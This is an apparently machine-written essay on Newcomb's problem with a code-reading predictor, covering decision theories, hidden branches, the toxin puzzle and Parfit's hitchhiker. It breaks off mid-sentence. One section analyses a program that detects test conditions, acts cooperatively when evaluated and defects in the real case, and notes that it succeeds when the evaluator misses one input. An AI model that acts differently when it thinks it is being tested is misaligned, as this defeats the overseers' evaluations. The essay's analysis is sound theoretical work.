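# Newcomb's Problem When the Predictor Reads the Agent's Full Source Code or Brain State

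## Newcomb's problem and a predictor that reads programs

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how an agent ought to choose. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. It puts the million in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and has good reason to trust the forecast, but doesn't know what it was.

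The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts that Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993. Many writers say little about how the predictor works. In one version, a code-reading predictor has the chooser's complete program, meaning the source code of a computer agent or the full state of a brain, and works out the choice from that. This may defeat the old plan of looking like a one-boxer beforehand and then taking both boxes, because the predictor also reads whatever would cause the switch.

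The agent can leave with one of four sums:

| | The predictor expected one-boxing | The predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking only the opaque box starts from the predictor's accuracy. If the agent takes both boxes, the predictor almost certainly expected that and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent who takes only the opaque box almost certainly gets $1,000,000.

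The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already either in the box or not, and the agent's choice can't change that. In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing here.

Readers disagreed about this early on. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*, consists mostly of Nozick's comments on letters about the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The other 22 proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible. Many one-boxers saw the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor, which Nozick thought too simple. Someone who accepts the argument expects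 to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Since such a two-boxer never hoped to fool the predictor, making the predictor better doesn't answer them.

### Two rules for choosing

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The agent evaluates each act by averaging its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities given that the agent does it. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose effects they expect to be best. An act can be evidence of something without causing it, and an agent following CDT does not count that evidence in the act's favor.

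Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through both calculations. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT values the two acts as follows:

- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000, which comes to (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher value when p × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Collecting the terms in p gives 2,000,000 × p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At p = 0.9, the value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

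The threshold depends on the size of the prizes. With K dollars in the transparent box and a possible M dollars in the opaque one, EDT takes one box when p is above 1/2 + K/(2M). Raising K to $100,000 while M stays at $1,000,000 raises the threshold to 0.55. The formula assumes that every dollar is worth the same, so someone who values each additional dollar less than the last will have a somewhat different threshold.

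What p measures also matters. Suppose 99% of people take one box, and a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. The opaque box is full whatever anyone does, so EDT recommends taking both. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised the worry in 1975 that high overall accuracy doesn't settle what EDT should recommend. Neal answers by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate for both groups. If the two accuracy rates differ, the condition for one-boxing at the standard prizes is that they add up to more than 1.001, whereas the rates in this example add up to exactly 1.

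Under CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. The agent's choice has no effect on the contents, so q is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for any q, however accurate the predictor is.

Nozick's comments in Gardner's column include a case meant to show why someone might ignore evidence as strong as a 99% correlation. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them died of an inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and would certainly have passed it on; the other didn't have it. People who inherit the gene also tend to inherit a leaning toward scholarly life. The son would slightly rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing baseball would be a sign that he lacks the gene, so he picks baseball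 to avoid an early death. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the son's choice doesn't affect which man is his father.

Whether Newcomb's problem is the same kind of case remains an open question. Nozick thought it was, and favoured taking two boxes. He also warned that a clear example can't settle an unclear one, because whatever makes the second case hard may also make its answer different. A gene that inclines people toward scholarship is very different from a predictor that has worked through the agent's whole decision procedure.

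### What Nozick said about the method

In 1969 Nozick asked the reader to imagine a being in whose predictions they have enormous confidence. It has often predicted the reader's own choices correctly and, as far as the reader knows, has never been wrong about them. It has also often been right about other people faced with the same two boxes. Nozick suggested that the being might be a friendly visitor from another planet with advanced science, but he didn't specify how it makes its predictions.

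Nozick ruled out some methods of prediction. As Neal points out, he set aside any influence running backwards in time. He also stipulated that the agent's actual decision is no part of the explanation of the forecast, so the being can't look ahead to see it. He had a rule against agents who choose at random. He remarked in a note that the forecast and the choice share part of their explanation, since both go back to the agent's earlier state. A code-reading predictor fits that remark well because it reads that earlier state.

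He gave no figure for the accuracy either, though he wrote that "it is crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct". He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were 0.6. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take only one. Several later philosophers have settled on 90%, which a predictor could reach while knowing rather little about the person.

By 1974, Gardner had printed a version in which the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology and measures the state of people's brains before predicting. Nozick added that it might also be God. Brain readings have since become common in versions of the problem. Gallow's review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* replaces the boxes with an envelope and the predictor with an evil genius who scanned the chooser's brain several years earlier.

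None of this amounts to a complete reading. Nozick's student takes measurements, though we aren't told how detailed they are, and feeds them into a theory that may be false. In 2018 the philosopher James Joyce made a brain examination part of the definition of the problem. Neal objects that this is too narrow, and he doubts that examining the brain is enough by itself for highly reliable prediction. His doubt is reasonable, because a choice depends on more than the chooser's makeup.

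### Programs, inputs and policies

A program is the complete procedure that turns what the chooser perceives into what it does, whether it runs in a computer or in a brain. Here is a small one:

1. Read the amount in the transparent box.
2. If the amount is more than $100,000, take both boxes.
3. Otherwise, take only the opaque box.

The input is everything the program receives from outside when it runs. The only input that affects what this program does is the amount on show. A human chooser's input would include whatever they see and hear, the time, and the result of any coin they toss.

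A program's policy is the full list of what it does for each possible input. The three-line program's policy is to one-box at $1,000, one-box at $100,000, two-box at $100,001, and so on, including for amounts that nobody will ever offer. Different programs can have the same policy. A programmer could swap the last two lines (adjusting the wording), or replace them with an enormous table of amounts and answers, and an observer who saw only the choices couldn't tell the difference. EDT would endorse the three-line program's policy if the opaque box might contain a million dollars and the predictor were right 55% of the time.

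The choice of boxes is the entry in that list for the input the program actually gets. The predictor has to work out that entry before the program produces it.

### Four things a predictor might go by

The easiest evidence to gather is what the chooser says. But an announcement is another output of the same program, and it need not match the program's choice of boxes. If a fourth line made the program above announce "I always take both" to anyone who asked, its choices would stay the same. Some of Gardner's correspondents had a human version in mind. If the predictor was still gathering evidence, they would do their best to decide on one box, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor. The plan might well have worked against a predictor that had only their words.

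A predictor could instead use a statistical profile, putting the chooser in a category and forecasting whichever choice people in that category have made more often. Neal argues that this could work with present-day methods, since groups of people differ on average in almost everything, and one-boxing is unlikely to be an exception. But a group's average is little help in predicting the choices of members who don't resemble the rest.

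Neal shows the difficulty with a quiz-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which an oracle named Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal objects that she could have worked this out before choosing, since her classmates all favour taking two boxes and she knows that Cassandra had no other information. Her own choice would then give her no further evidence about the contents, so EDT would also recommend taking both boxes and there would be no puzzle.

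Neal then alters the story. The student is new to philosophy, hasn't heard her classmates' opinions, and used to be a military intelligence officer. She can no longer deduce the forecast, but she may think she is unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still have no skill at predicting former intelligence officers, so the 99% figure may not apply to her.

Past behaviour is at least evidence about the chooser, since it shows what the policy outputs for inputs that have already come up. Suppose the three-line program has played fifty rounds with between $1,000 and $50,000 on show and has one-boxed every time. A predictor that relies on this record will wrongly expect the program to one-box with $200,000 on show. Most human choosers would have no such record, because each person plays the standard problem only once, and the predictor would have to extrapolate from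 how they behaved in quite different situations.

A longer record of past behavior may not help a predictor. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the machine replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. He had just mentioned a thousand years as a reasonable time for such a study. At two seconds a reply, a thousand years of nonstop questioning would produce about 16 billion replies, covering fewer than one in 500,000 of the possible inputs.

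Turing meant this as a challenge and did not prove that a cleverer observer couldn't find the pattern. He wanted to show that laws of behaviour might govern people even if nobody had discovered them. It is still a good example for the predictor's case, because anyone who has the code can run it on their own machine with the untried number and read the answer two seconds later.

Someone who has a program must still run it, or do equivalent work, to find out its replies. A listing of Turing's program doesn't display them. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the fallacy of assuming that a mind presented with a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Likewise, a chooser's complete program gives a predictor the whole policy in principle, including responses to situations the chooser has never faced, but the predictor learns a particular response only by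 supplying the input and following the program through. It can do this by reasoning about the code or by simulating the chooser, which means running a copy of the code.

Predicting the three-line program's choice takes only a moment. The predictor knows that the transparent box will hold $1,000, follows the program to its third line, and puts the million in the opaque box, even if the program has never played before.

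## Why a hidden branch in the program earns nothing

An obvious way to try to beat a code-reading predictor is to add a line to the program. The chooser wants to look like a one-boxer and still leave with both boxes, so it runs something like this:

1. If someone asks what you would do in Newcomb's problem, answer "one box".
2. If the two boxes are in front of you, take both.

The second line is a hidden branch, an if-statement that makes the program act differently at the boxes from what it says beforehand. A predictor that reads these two lines leaves the opaque box empty, and the program collects $1,000. Any competent programmer could make that prediction. Making the program longer or disguising the branch better does not increase the payout.

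### One value decides the payoff

Treat the program as a function f, which takes an input and returns an act. Write x for the input that the program gets at the real boxes, including the sight of the boxes, the $1,000 on show and the time of day. The game then runs as follows:

1. Beforehand, the predictor works out f(x) from the code.
2. It puts the million in the opaque box if and only if f(x) is "one box".
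3. At the boxes, the program receives x and does f(x).
4. If f(x) is "one box", the program takes a full box and gets $1,000,000.
5. If f(x) is "both boxes", the program takes $1,000 and an empty box.

To collect $1,001,000, a program would have to face a full box, which requires f(x) to be "one box", and take both boxes, which requires f(x) to be "both boxes". A function has only one value for each input, so no deterministic program can do this. The same reasoning rules out $0, which would require a program to take only one box and find it empty. The program's behavior on other inputs makes no difference.

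Vladimir Slepnev wrote the problem as a few lines of code in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). A function named "agent" returns 1 for one box or 2 for both. A second function, "world", calls agent to decide whether the opaque box holds the million, calls it again to decide whether to add the thousand, and returns the total. The first call is the only part of the code that represents the predictor. Neither function takes any input, because Slepnev built the whole situation into the code. As *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out, the code alone determines the output of such a program, so both calls to agent must return the same number.

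Slepnev also noted that anyone can prove, without looking at the agent's code, that the total is 1,000,000 if agent returns 1 and 1,000 if it returns 2. Disguise therefore doesn't help, because however elaborate the agent is, it affects the total only through the single number it returns. You could replace both calls to agent in world with 1, or both with 2, and get the same totals. The game could pay $1,001,000 only if the two calls returned different numbers, which would mean the predictor was wrong.

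A committed two-boxer can accept all of this, because the argument only compares what different programs earn. It leaves open what a chooser should do once the contents of the box are fixed. One could go further and say the real decision took place before the predictor read the program, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

### When the predictor only asks

The two-line program at the start of this section would be a good plan if the predictor had to rely on the chooser's word. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the predictor is a superintelligence called Omega, which sets down the boxes and flies away before the chooser picks. Suppose Omega lands, explains the rules and discovers that its brain scanner is broken. It asks the chooser "one box or both?" and bases its prediction on the answer. It cannot check whether the answer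 is true and will never come back.

In the simplest version, which has no boxes, Omega pays $1,000,000 to anyone who claims to be a one-boxer and $1,000 to anyone who claims to be a two-boxer. CDT and EDT both recommend claiming to be a one-boxer, whether or not it's true, because the claim directly causes the payment.

Omega might instead fill the boxes according to the chooser's answer and then leave. In that case, the best plan is to say "one box" and take both, which earns $1,001,000. CDT and EDT agree on this too, because the answer fixes the contents, and taking both boxes neither changes them nor gives further evidence about them.

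There are four programs to compare, depending on what a program announces and what it then does:

| The program announces | At the boxes it takes | Payoff if the predictor asks | Payoff if the predictor reads the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One box" | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| "One box" | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| "Both boxes" | One box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| "Both boxes" | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

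If the predictor asks a program what it will do, the program gets $1,000,000 for announcing "one box" and another $1,000 for taking both. The two amounts are independent, so a program can collect both. If the predictor reads the code instead, the announcement has no effect on the payoff. For example, a program that announces "both boxes" and then takes one gets nothing when the predictor asks, which is the lowest payoff, but ties for the highest when the predictor reads the code.

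A chooser might not know which kind of predictor it is facing. Let r be the probability that the predictor reads the code, and 1 − r the probability that it only asks. On average, the program that announces "one box" and takes both earns:

(1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × r

The program that announces one box and takes one box earns $1,000,000 whether or not the predictor reads its code. Compared with that program, the hidden branch gains $1,000 if the predictor doesn't read the code and loses $999,000 if it does. With these prizes, the branch does better on average only if r, the probability that the predictor reads the code, is below 0.001.

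### Why the predictor doesn't have to find the branch

If the predictor worked by searching the code for a suspicious line, the programmer could try spreading the branch over thousands of lines or making its condition so obscure that nobody would guess its purpose. The usual reply, that nobody can hide an if-statement from a scan of the entire brain, is true in the sense that the scan contains the branch, but the predictor might still fail to recognise it.

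Recognising the branch isn't necessary, though. The predictor only has to evaluate the program on x, and doing so triggers the branch.

Suppose a program multiplies the date by a large number, uses the last four digits of the result to find an entry in a table of 10,000 numbers, and takes both boxes if the entry is even. Its programmer has arranged the table so that the entry for the day of the real game is even. The predictor doesn't need to understand the table's purpose, which a reader could miss even after studying it for a week. It runs the calculation with the date of the game, finds an even number and leaves the opaque box empty.

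Encrypting the branch doesn't help either. The program must decrypt the branch to run it, so the key must be in the program or arrive with the input. A predictor that has the program and the input can decrypt the branch too.

The chooser doesn't have to plan the branch. A person may intend to take one box, reflect that the money is already there or it isn't, and reach for both. If that thought results from the state of their brain together with what they see and hear, then a predictor that evaluates the brain on the same input will predict both the thought and the change of mind that follows.

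A branch loses the million only if it makes the program take both boxes on the input that the predictor is evaluating. Suppose a program plays many rounds. In some, a human programmer who has read its code fills the opaque box only if the program will take just that box. In the others, a fair coin toss decides whether the box is full. A label tells the program which kind of round it is in. The best program has an open if-statement that takes one box if the label says "code reader" and both if it says "coin". It earns $1,000,000 in every code-reader round, because the human evaluates it with that label and sees that it takes one box. In the coin rounds it averages $501,000, while a program that always takes one box averages $500,000.

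### A program that one-boxes only in tests

A cleverer programmer might give up on hiding the branch and try to control when the predictor sees it in action:

1. Look for signs that this is a test.
2. If there are any, take one box.
3. Otherwise, take both boxes.

A hidden branch can fool a predictor that doesn't have the code and relies on sample runs. For example, the predictor might put the program through fifty practice rounds with play money before the real game. The program detects the play money and takes one box every time, so the predictor concludes that it is a one-boxer and fills the opaque box. In the real game, the program detects real money, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

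The predictor has learned only what f does on fifty practice inputs, and x isn't one of them. Another thousand practice rounds with play money wouldn't help. Fifty out of fifty would be strong evidence if the real game were another round of the same kind, but the programmer built this program to exploit the difference between practice and the real game. The three-line program's record could also mislead a predictor, but only by accident.

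The predictor could make the practice rounds more realistic by using real money and setting the program's clock to Saturday. Each improvement removes a sign that the program might use to recognize a practice round. If the predictor removes all of them, the practice input is the same as x, and the practice run shows exactly what the program will do in the real game.

A predictor that has the code can evaluate it directly on Saturday's input, when the money is real. Line 1 detects no sign of a test in that input, so the evaluation skips line 2 and goes to line 3. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and on Saturday the program collects $1,000.

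Line 1 detects a test only by signs in the input, and the predictor has supplied an input that has none. The program therefore doesn't take one box in the predictor's evaluation, even though the evaluation is a kind of test and the program is supposed to take one box in tests. If the programmer made line 1 so sensitive that it detected a test even in the real game, the program would take one box on Saturday. The predictor would have worked that out too, and the program would get its million.

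### Four conditions

So far the argument has assumed that the predictor calculates exactly the value that the program later acts on. A real predictor would have some copy of the code, which we can call g, and some idea of the input, which we can call y. It fills the box according to g(y), while the program does f(x). If g(y) is "one box" and f(x) is "both boxes", the program gets $1,001,000 after all. To rule that out, the argument needs four conditions:

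1. The code that the predictor reads is the code that runs at the boxes.
2. The predictor knows every input that the program will receive.
3. The evaluation finishes before the predictor has to fill the box.
4. Nothing lets the program tell the evaluation from the real case.

An accomplice could break the first condition by replacing a one-boxing program with a two-boxing one after the predictor has finished reading. A program that rewrites itself doesn't break it. If the code contains an instruction to become a two-boxer on Friday night, the predictor has read that instruction and can work out what the program will do on Saturday. Likewise, a two-boxing program that is certain to turn itself into a one-boxer before the game gets the million. However, checking a program's source code doesn't settle what the running program will do, as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed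 with a doctored compiler.

Brains make the first condition harder to meet because they change all the time. Gallow's evil genius has a scan that is several years old. Even if the scan were perfect, the genius would also need all the brain's inputs since then to work out how it had changed.

A predictor that reads a program's code perfectly can still mispredict its choice if it is wrong about a single input. The three-line program takes one box unless the transparent box holds more than $100,000. Suppose the predictor expects the transparent box to hold $1,000 and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box, but somebody then puts $200,000 in the transparent box instead. The program takes both boxes and leaves with $1,200,000. Similarly, a phone call from a persuasive friend could change a person's choice after the prediction, and the predictor could miss this if it had scanned only that person.

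Random bits are inputs too. If a program tosses a coin to make its choice, its output is definite only when x includes the result of the toss. A predictor that can't know the result in advance can't work out f(x). The claim that no program collects $1,001,000 therefore covers deterministic programs, and a program that tosses coins counts as deterministic only if the predictor knows how they will land.

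In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the predictor must be running a simulation of you so detailed that it is a copy of you. He describes a chooser who adds up the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Any memory could decide the choice in this way, so Aaronson calls the prediction problem "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can reliably solve it for you should be able to predict everything else about you.

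That conclusion is too strong for many choosers. The three-line program reads only one number, and a predictor that knows this can ignore everything else on the computer. Similarly, to predict a person who takes one box out of settled conviction, the predictor might not need a list of everyone they met at summer camp. But it can leave such details out only if it knows the choice doesn't depend on them. For someone who might start counting letters, it can safely leave out very little.

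The third condition is that the predictor has time to finish its simulation before it fills the box. If the program has to choose within an hour of seeing the boxes, a predictor whose computer runs it twice as fast can simulate the choice in at most half an hour. If the program has no time limit, or the predictor's computer is slower, the predictor may have to fill the box before it has an answer. No method can predict the behaviour of every possible program, but a program that reliably chooses within an hour can in principle be predicted.

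When the predictor runs out of time, the result depends on what it does by default. Suppose it puts in the million only if it has shown that the program will take one box. A program that is too slow to evaluate and eventually takes one box then gets $0, which the original argument ruled out. A slow program that takes both boxes gets $1,000, so being slow gains it nothing. If the predictor instead fills the box unless it has shown that the program will take both, the slow two-boxer gets $1,001,000. To discourage stalling, the predictor should leave the box empty by default.

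When the predictor has a time limit, the payoff no longer depends only on f(x). A short program and a tangled one may do the same thing on every input, yet the predictor may finish evaluating only one of them. A commenter on Slepnev's post noted that, with finite resources, you may be able to prove different things about two programs even if they always compute the same result. If the box stays empty when the predictor runs out of time, a one-boxer therefore has a reason to keep its code simple.

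The fourth condition matters most when the predictor runs the program instead of reasoning about its code. A program running on the predictor's computer might detect that the clock says Friday or that there is no network connection, and use either fact as a sign that the real game hasn't started. If the predictor only reasons about the code, there is no test run in which the program could detect such signs, but the predictor still has to reason about the right input.

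A predictor that meets the second condition in full also meets the fourth. The program can detect a simulation only through its input, and if the predictor supplies exactly x, that input is the same as in the real game. A discussion on the website of Constructor Theory, a research programme in physics, applies this to a chooser that reasons its way to a decision. If the simulation is perfect, the simulated chooser reasons as the real one does and reaches the same conclusion. Aaronson considers someone who pinches themselves to try to prove that they are the real chooser. The pinch proves nothing, because the simulated chooser does and says exactly the same.

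In practice, the predictor can fail by overlooking one of the program's inputs. The test-detecting program needs only one reliable difference between the evaluation and the real game. If the predictor supplies real money and an empty room but leaves the clock on Friday, the program takes one box in the simulation and both boxes in the real game on Saturday, and gets $1,001,000.

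## Promises, intentions and self-prediction

The two-line program was designed to output a false statement, but a person can also mislead a predictor without lying. Someone may tell Omega "I'll take one box", mean it, and still take both.

Suppose four people all announce "one box":

- Ann is lying and already plans to take both.
- Ben expects to take one box, because he agreed with the argument for it when he read about the problem. He hasn't actually decided anything, and when he sees the $1,000 he will take both.
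- Cara has decided to take one box. At the boxes she will think again and take both.
- Dev will take one box, and nothing he sees or thinks of at the boxes will change that.

The payoff from a promise, an intention or a self-prediction depends on what the predictor can detect. A predictor that can perfectly detect lies fills the opaque box for anyone who says they will take only that box and believes it. One that can perfectly detect intentions fills it for anyone who now intends to take only that box, and one that reads the agent's code fills it for anyone who will actually do so.

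| | Lie detector | Intention detector | Code-reading predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (a lie) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ben (a sincere but false self-prediction) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cara (an intention she will drop) | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Dev (a disposition that will hold) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Ben and Cara pass the lie detector because it only checks whether they say what they believe. Their beliefs, like their announcements, can differ from what they do at the boxes.

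Ben's condition is sometimes called belief in belief, a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Ben believes that he believes in one-boxing. If he caught himself planning how to spend $1,001,000, that would be a sign that he doesn't believe in it. The opposite mistake is also possible, since someone who has defended two-boxing for years may lose their nerve in front of the boxes and leave the $1,000 behind.

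### The toxin puzzle

Could anyone get into Cara's position on purpose, by forming an intention they plan to drop? *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an offer that seems to reward this. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and you have no doubt that it works. If you pass, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m., hours before you are due to drink. You are then free to change your mind and keep the money.

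A person who plans to intend tonight and change their mind after midnight doesn't intend to drink. At most, Kavka says, they intend to intend. The contract also rules out outside help, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, signing your assets over to a political party you dislike, or getting a hypnotist to implant the intention. Gritting your teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin" doesn't produce the intention either.

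Kavka's explanation is that an intention is a disposition to act which rests on reasons for the act. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. You can't intend to do something if you expect to have no reason to do it and a good reason not to.
2. By tomorrow afternoon the money will be in your account or it won't, and drinking can't change that.
3. You will therefore have no reason to drink, and the prospect of a day's illness will be a good reason not to.
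4. You know all this tonight, so you can't intend to drink.

The million dollars gives you a reason to want to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Kavka compares this with belief. Offering someone a fortune to believe that the Moon is hollow gives them no evidence that it is, and most people couldn't believe it just to collect the money.

Step 2 applies the argument for taking both boxes to the decision whether to drink the vial's contents. Kavka's chooser remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to find that earlier winners were the people who drank. But a private investigator reports that nobody has had the offer before or, in another version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. Either way, the chooser lacks the evidence that a one-boxer would rely on.

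The scanner also checks less than a code-reading predictor does. It checks at midnight whether the person intends to drink the toxin, so someone who sincerely forms that intention and later drops it keeps the million. A predictor that evaluated the same person's program on the next afternoon's input would predict that they won't drink it.

Philosophers still disagree about why the intention is so hard to form. *Intentions, action, and reasons* (Semerani 2025) discusses one explanation, which is that the benefits of being in a state, such as intending, aren't real reasons for an intention. If that is right, the chooser would still find the intention just as hard to form.

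Really intending to drink can pay more than pretending to, even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of current lie detection between 0.70 and 0.80 for both true and false statements. At 0.75, a person who really intends to drink would collect $750,000 on average, compared with $250,000 for a person who only pretends.

### A case for drinking it

The philosopher David Gauthier thinks a rational person would drink the toxin. Edward McClennen had defended a similar view, called resolute choice, on which an agent can adopt a plan and carry it out because they adopted it, even if some other act looks better at the time. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* calls these two the most prominent dissenters on the puzzle.

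Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) starts with an example of two farmers. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better by harvesting together. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But once you have helped me, I would gain nothing by helping you, not even a better reputation, because I'm selling my farm and retiring to Florida. I'm a poor liar and you are a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance would persuade you. I can't sincerely assure you that I will do something if I expect to have no sufficient reason to do it, so we both harvest alone.

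Gauthier argues that agents who judge each act only by what would follow from it can't give assurances that would make their lives go better. He proposes judging a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the options it opens up. On his account, it is rational to carry out a commitment if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin in Kavka's puzzle passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

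Gauthier also imagines that you could convince the donor by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. Most people would think this worth doing for a million dollars. Deciding to drink the toxin gets you the same million without the bad night, so he thinks it must be at least as rational.

The test doesn't support every sincere commitment. If a threat fails, carrying it out normally leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. A rational person therefore wouldn't carry it out, and so couldn't sincerely make the threat.

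The test has a further problem when outcomes depend on luck. Gauthier imagines a harvest in which mutual help is worth 8 to me with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Giving and keeping the assurance is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average, so I would like to give it. But in the unlucky case, keeping it leaves me worse off than if I had never given it, so the test doesn't require me to keep it. You can work this out too, and since an assurance with that exception is worth 8 to you and harvesting alone is worth 9, you refuse. My exception works much like a hidden branch, and I lose your help because of it even though I never lied about it. Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to a general policy of giving and keeping assurances, which can be worth having even if it sometimes turns out badly.

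Someone who sides with Kavka can accept that a person is better off being the sort who drinks the toxin, and still deny that drinking it is rational. An example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports this position. An armed robber tells a man to open his safe or see his children shot. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, so threats stop working on him. He was rational to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is not rational.

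Gauthier replies that this view makes rationality undermine itself, and that an account without this defect is better. That is a reason to look for another account, but it doesn't show that a person with the money already in the bank has a reason to make themselves ill. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's reply and McClennen's. A code-reading predictor only needs to work out whether this particular person will drink, and it could do that for a follower of Gauthier or of Kavka without settling the dispute.

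### Parfit's hitchhiker

In another of Parfit's examples, your car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver around stops. You have no money with you, so you promise to pay a large reward once you get home. You never do anything that you believe will be worse for you, and you can't lie convincingly because a blush or your tone of voice always gives you away. Paying once you are home would only make you worse off, so you know that you wouldn't do it. The driver can tell, and leaves you there for the night.

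Parfit argues that you can't simply decide to keep the promise, even though that decision would get you home, because you can't decide to do what you know you won't do. If you can make the decision, you must believe that you will sometimes act against your own interests. He also assumes that you wouldn't believe this about yourself unless it was true.

Without that assumption, Ben gets a lift. He sincerely expects to pay, his face shows it, and he changes his mind at home. A driver who reads faces can learn at most what travellers believe about themselves. If travellers' forecasts of their own behaviour are right 80% of the time, a driver who relies on them will also be right 80% of the time, even if the driver catches every lie. A driver with the traveller's complete program wouldn't have this limit, provided the driver evaluated it on what the traveller will see after the journey.

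In *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a traveller in the desert will die without a lift, and the price is $1,000 from a cash machine in town. The driver is Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying tiny facial expressions. He may also ask whether the traveller has really thought it through, or is trying to think one thing now while knowing they will think another in the city. These questions are good for catching Ben and Cara because they push the traveller to do some of the later reasoning in the desert, where the driver can watch.

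An agent that follows CDT won't pay once it reaches town, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. EDT also recommends refusing, although it recommends one-boxing in the standard Newcomb's problem. The traveller can already see that they are in town, so paying would give them no further evidence that they were rescued. Neither agent can honestly promise to pay, so both die in the desert. Yudkowsky prefers what he calls logical decision theories, which recommend paying because the same decision procedure determines both what the traveller does in town and what their face reveals in the desert.

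Being someone who would pay can be worthwhile even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. Suppose the driver rescues 60% of those who would pay the $1,000 and 50% of those who wouldn't, and you value your life at $1,000,000. The expected value of being someone who would pay is 0.6 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = $599,400, compared with $500,000 for someone who wouldn't.

### How visible a disposition has to be

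Gauthier had worked out a more general version of this calculation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He calls people opaque if others can't tell what their dispositions are, and transparent if others can tell with certainty. He thinks real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing but are sometimes wrong.

Gauthier's test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act that is best for itself, so in a single game it never cooperates. A constrained maximiser cooperates if it expects the other player to do the same, and otherwise doesn't.

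Being a constrained maximiser brings no advantage if everyone is opaque, because nobody can respond to a disposition they can't detect. If everyone is transparent, constrained maximisers cooperate with one another, and straightforward maximisers find no one to exploit. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* examines two opposing arguments that Gauthier presents for the transparent case. Gauthier rejects the one that favours straightforward maximisers because he thinks it wrongly treats the chance of meeting cooperation as the same for both dispositions, when transparent people cooperate only with those they can see will cooperate in return. A two-boxer similarly treats the chance that the box is full as the same for both acts, although the two-boxer is comparing acts and Gauthier is comparing dispositions.

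For translucent people, the result depends on how often they recognise one another. Suppose a player gets $300 for exploiting a cooperator, $200 if both cooperate, $100 if neither does, and nothing if the other player exploits them. Let s be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let m be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let e be the chance that a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit a constrained one when they meet. The average payoffs are:

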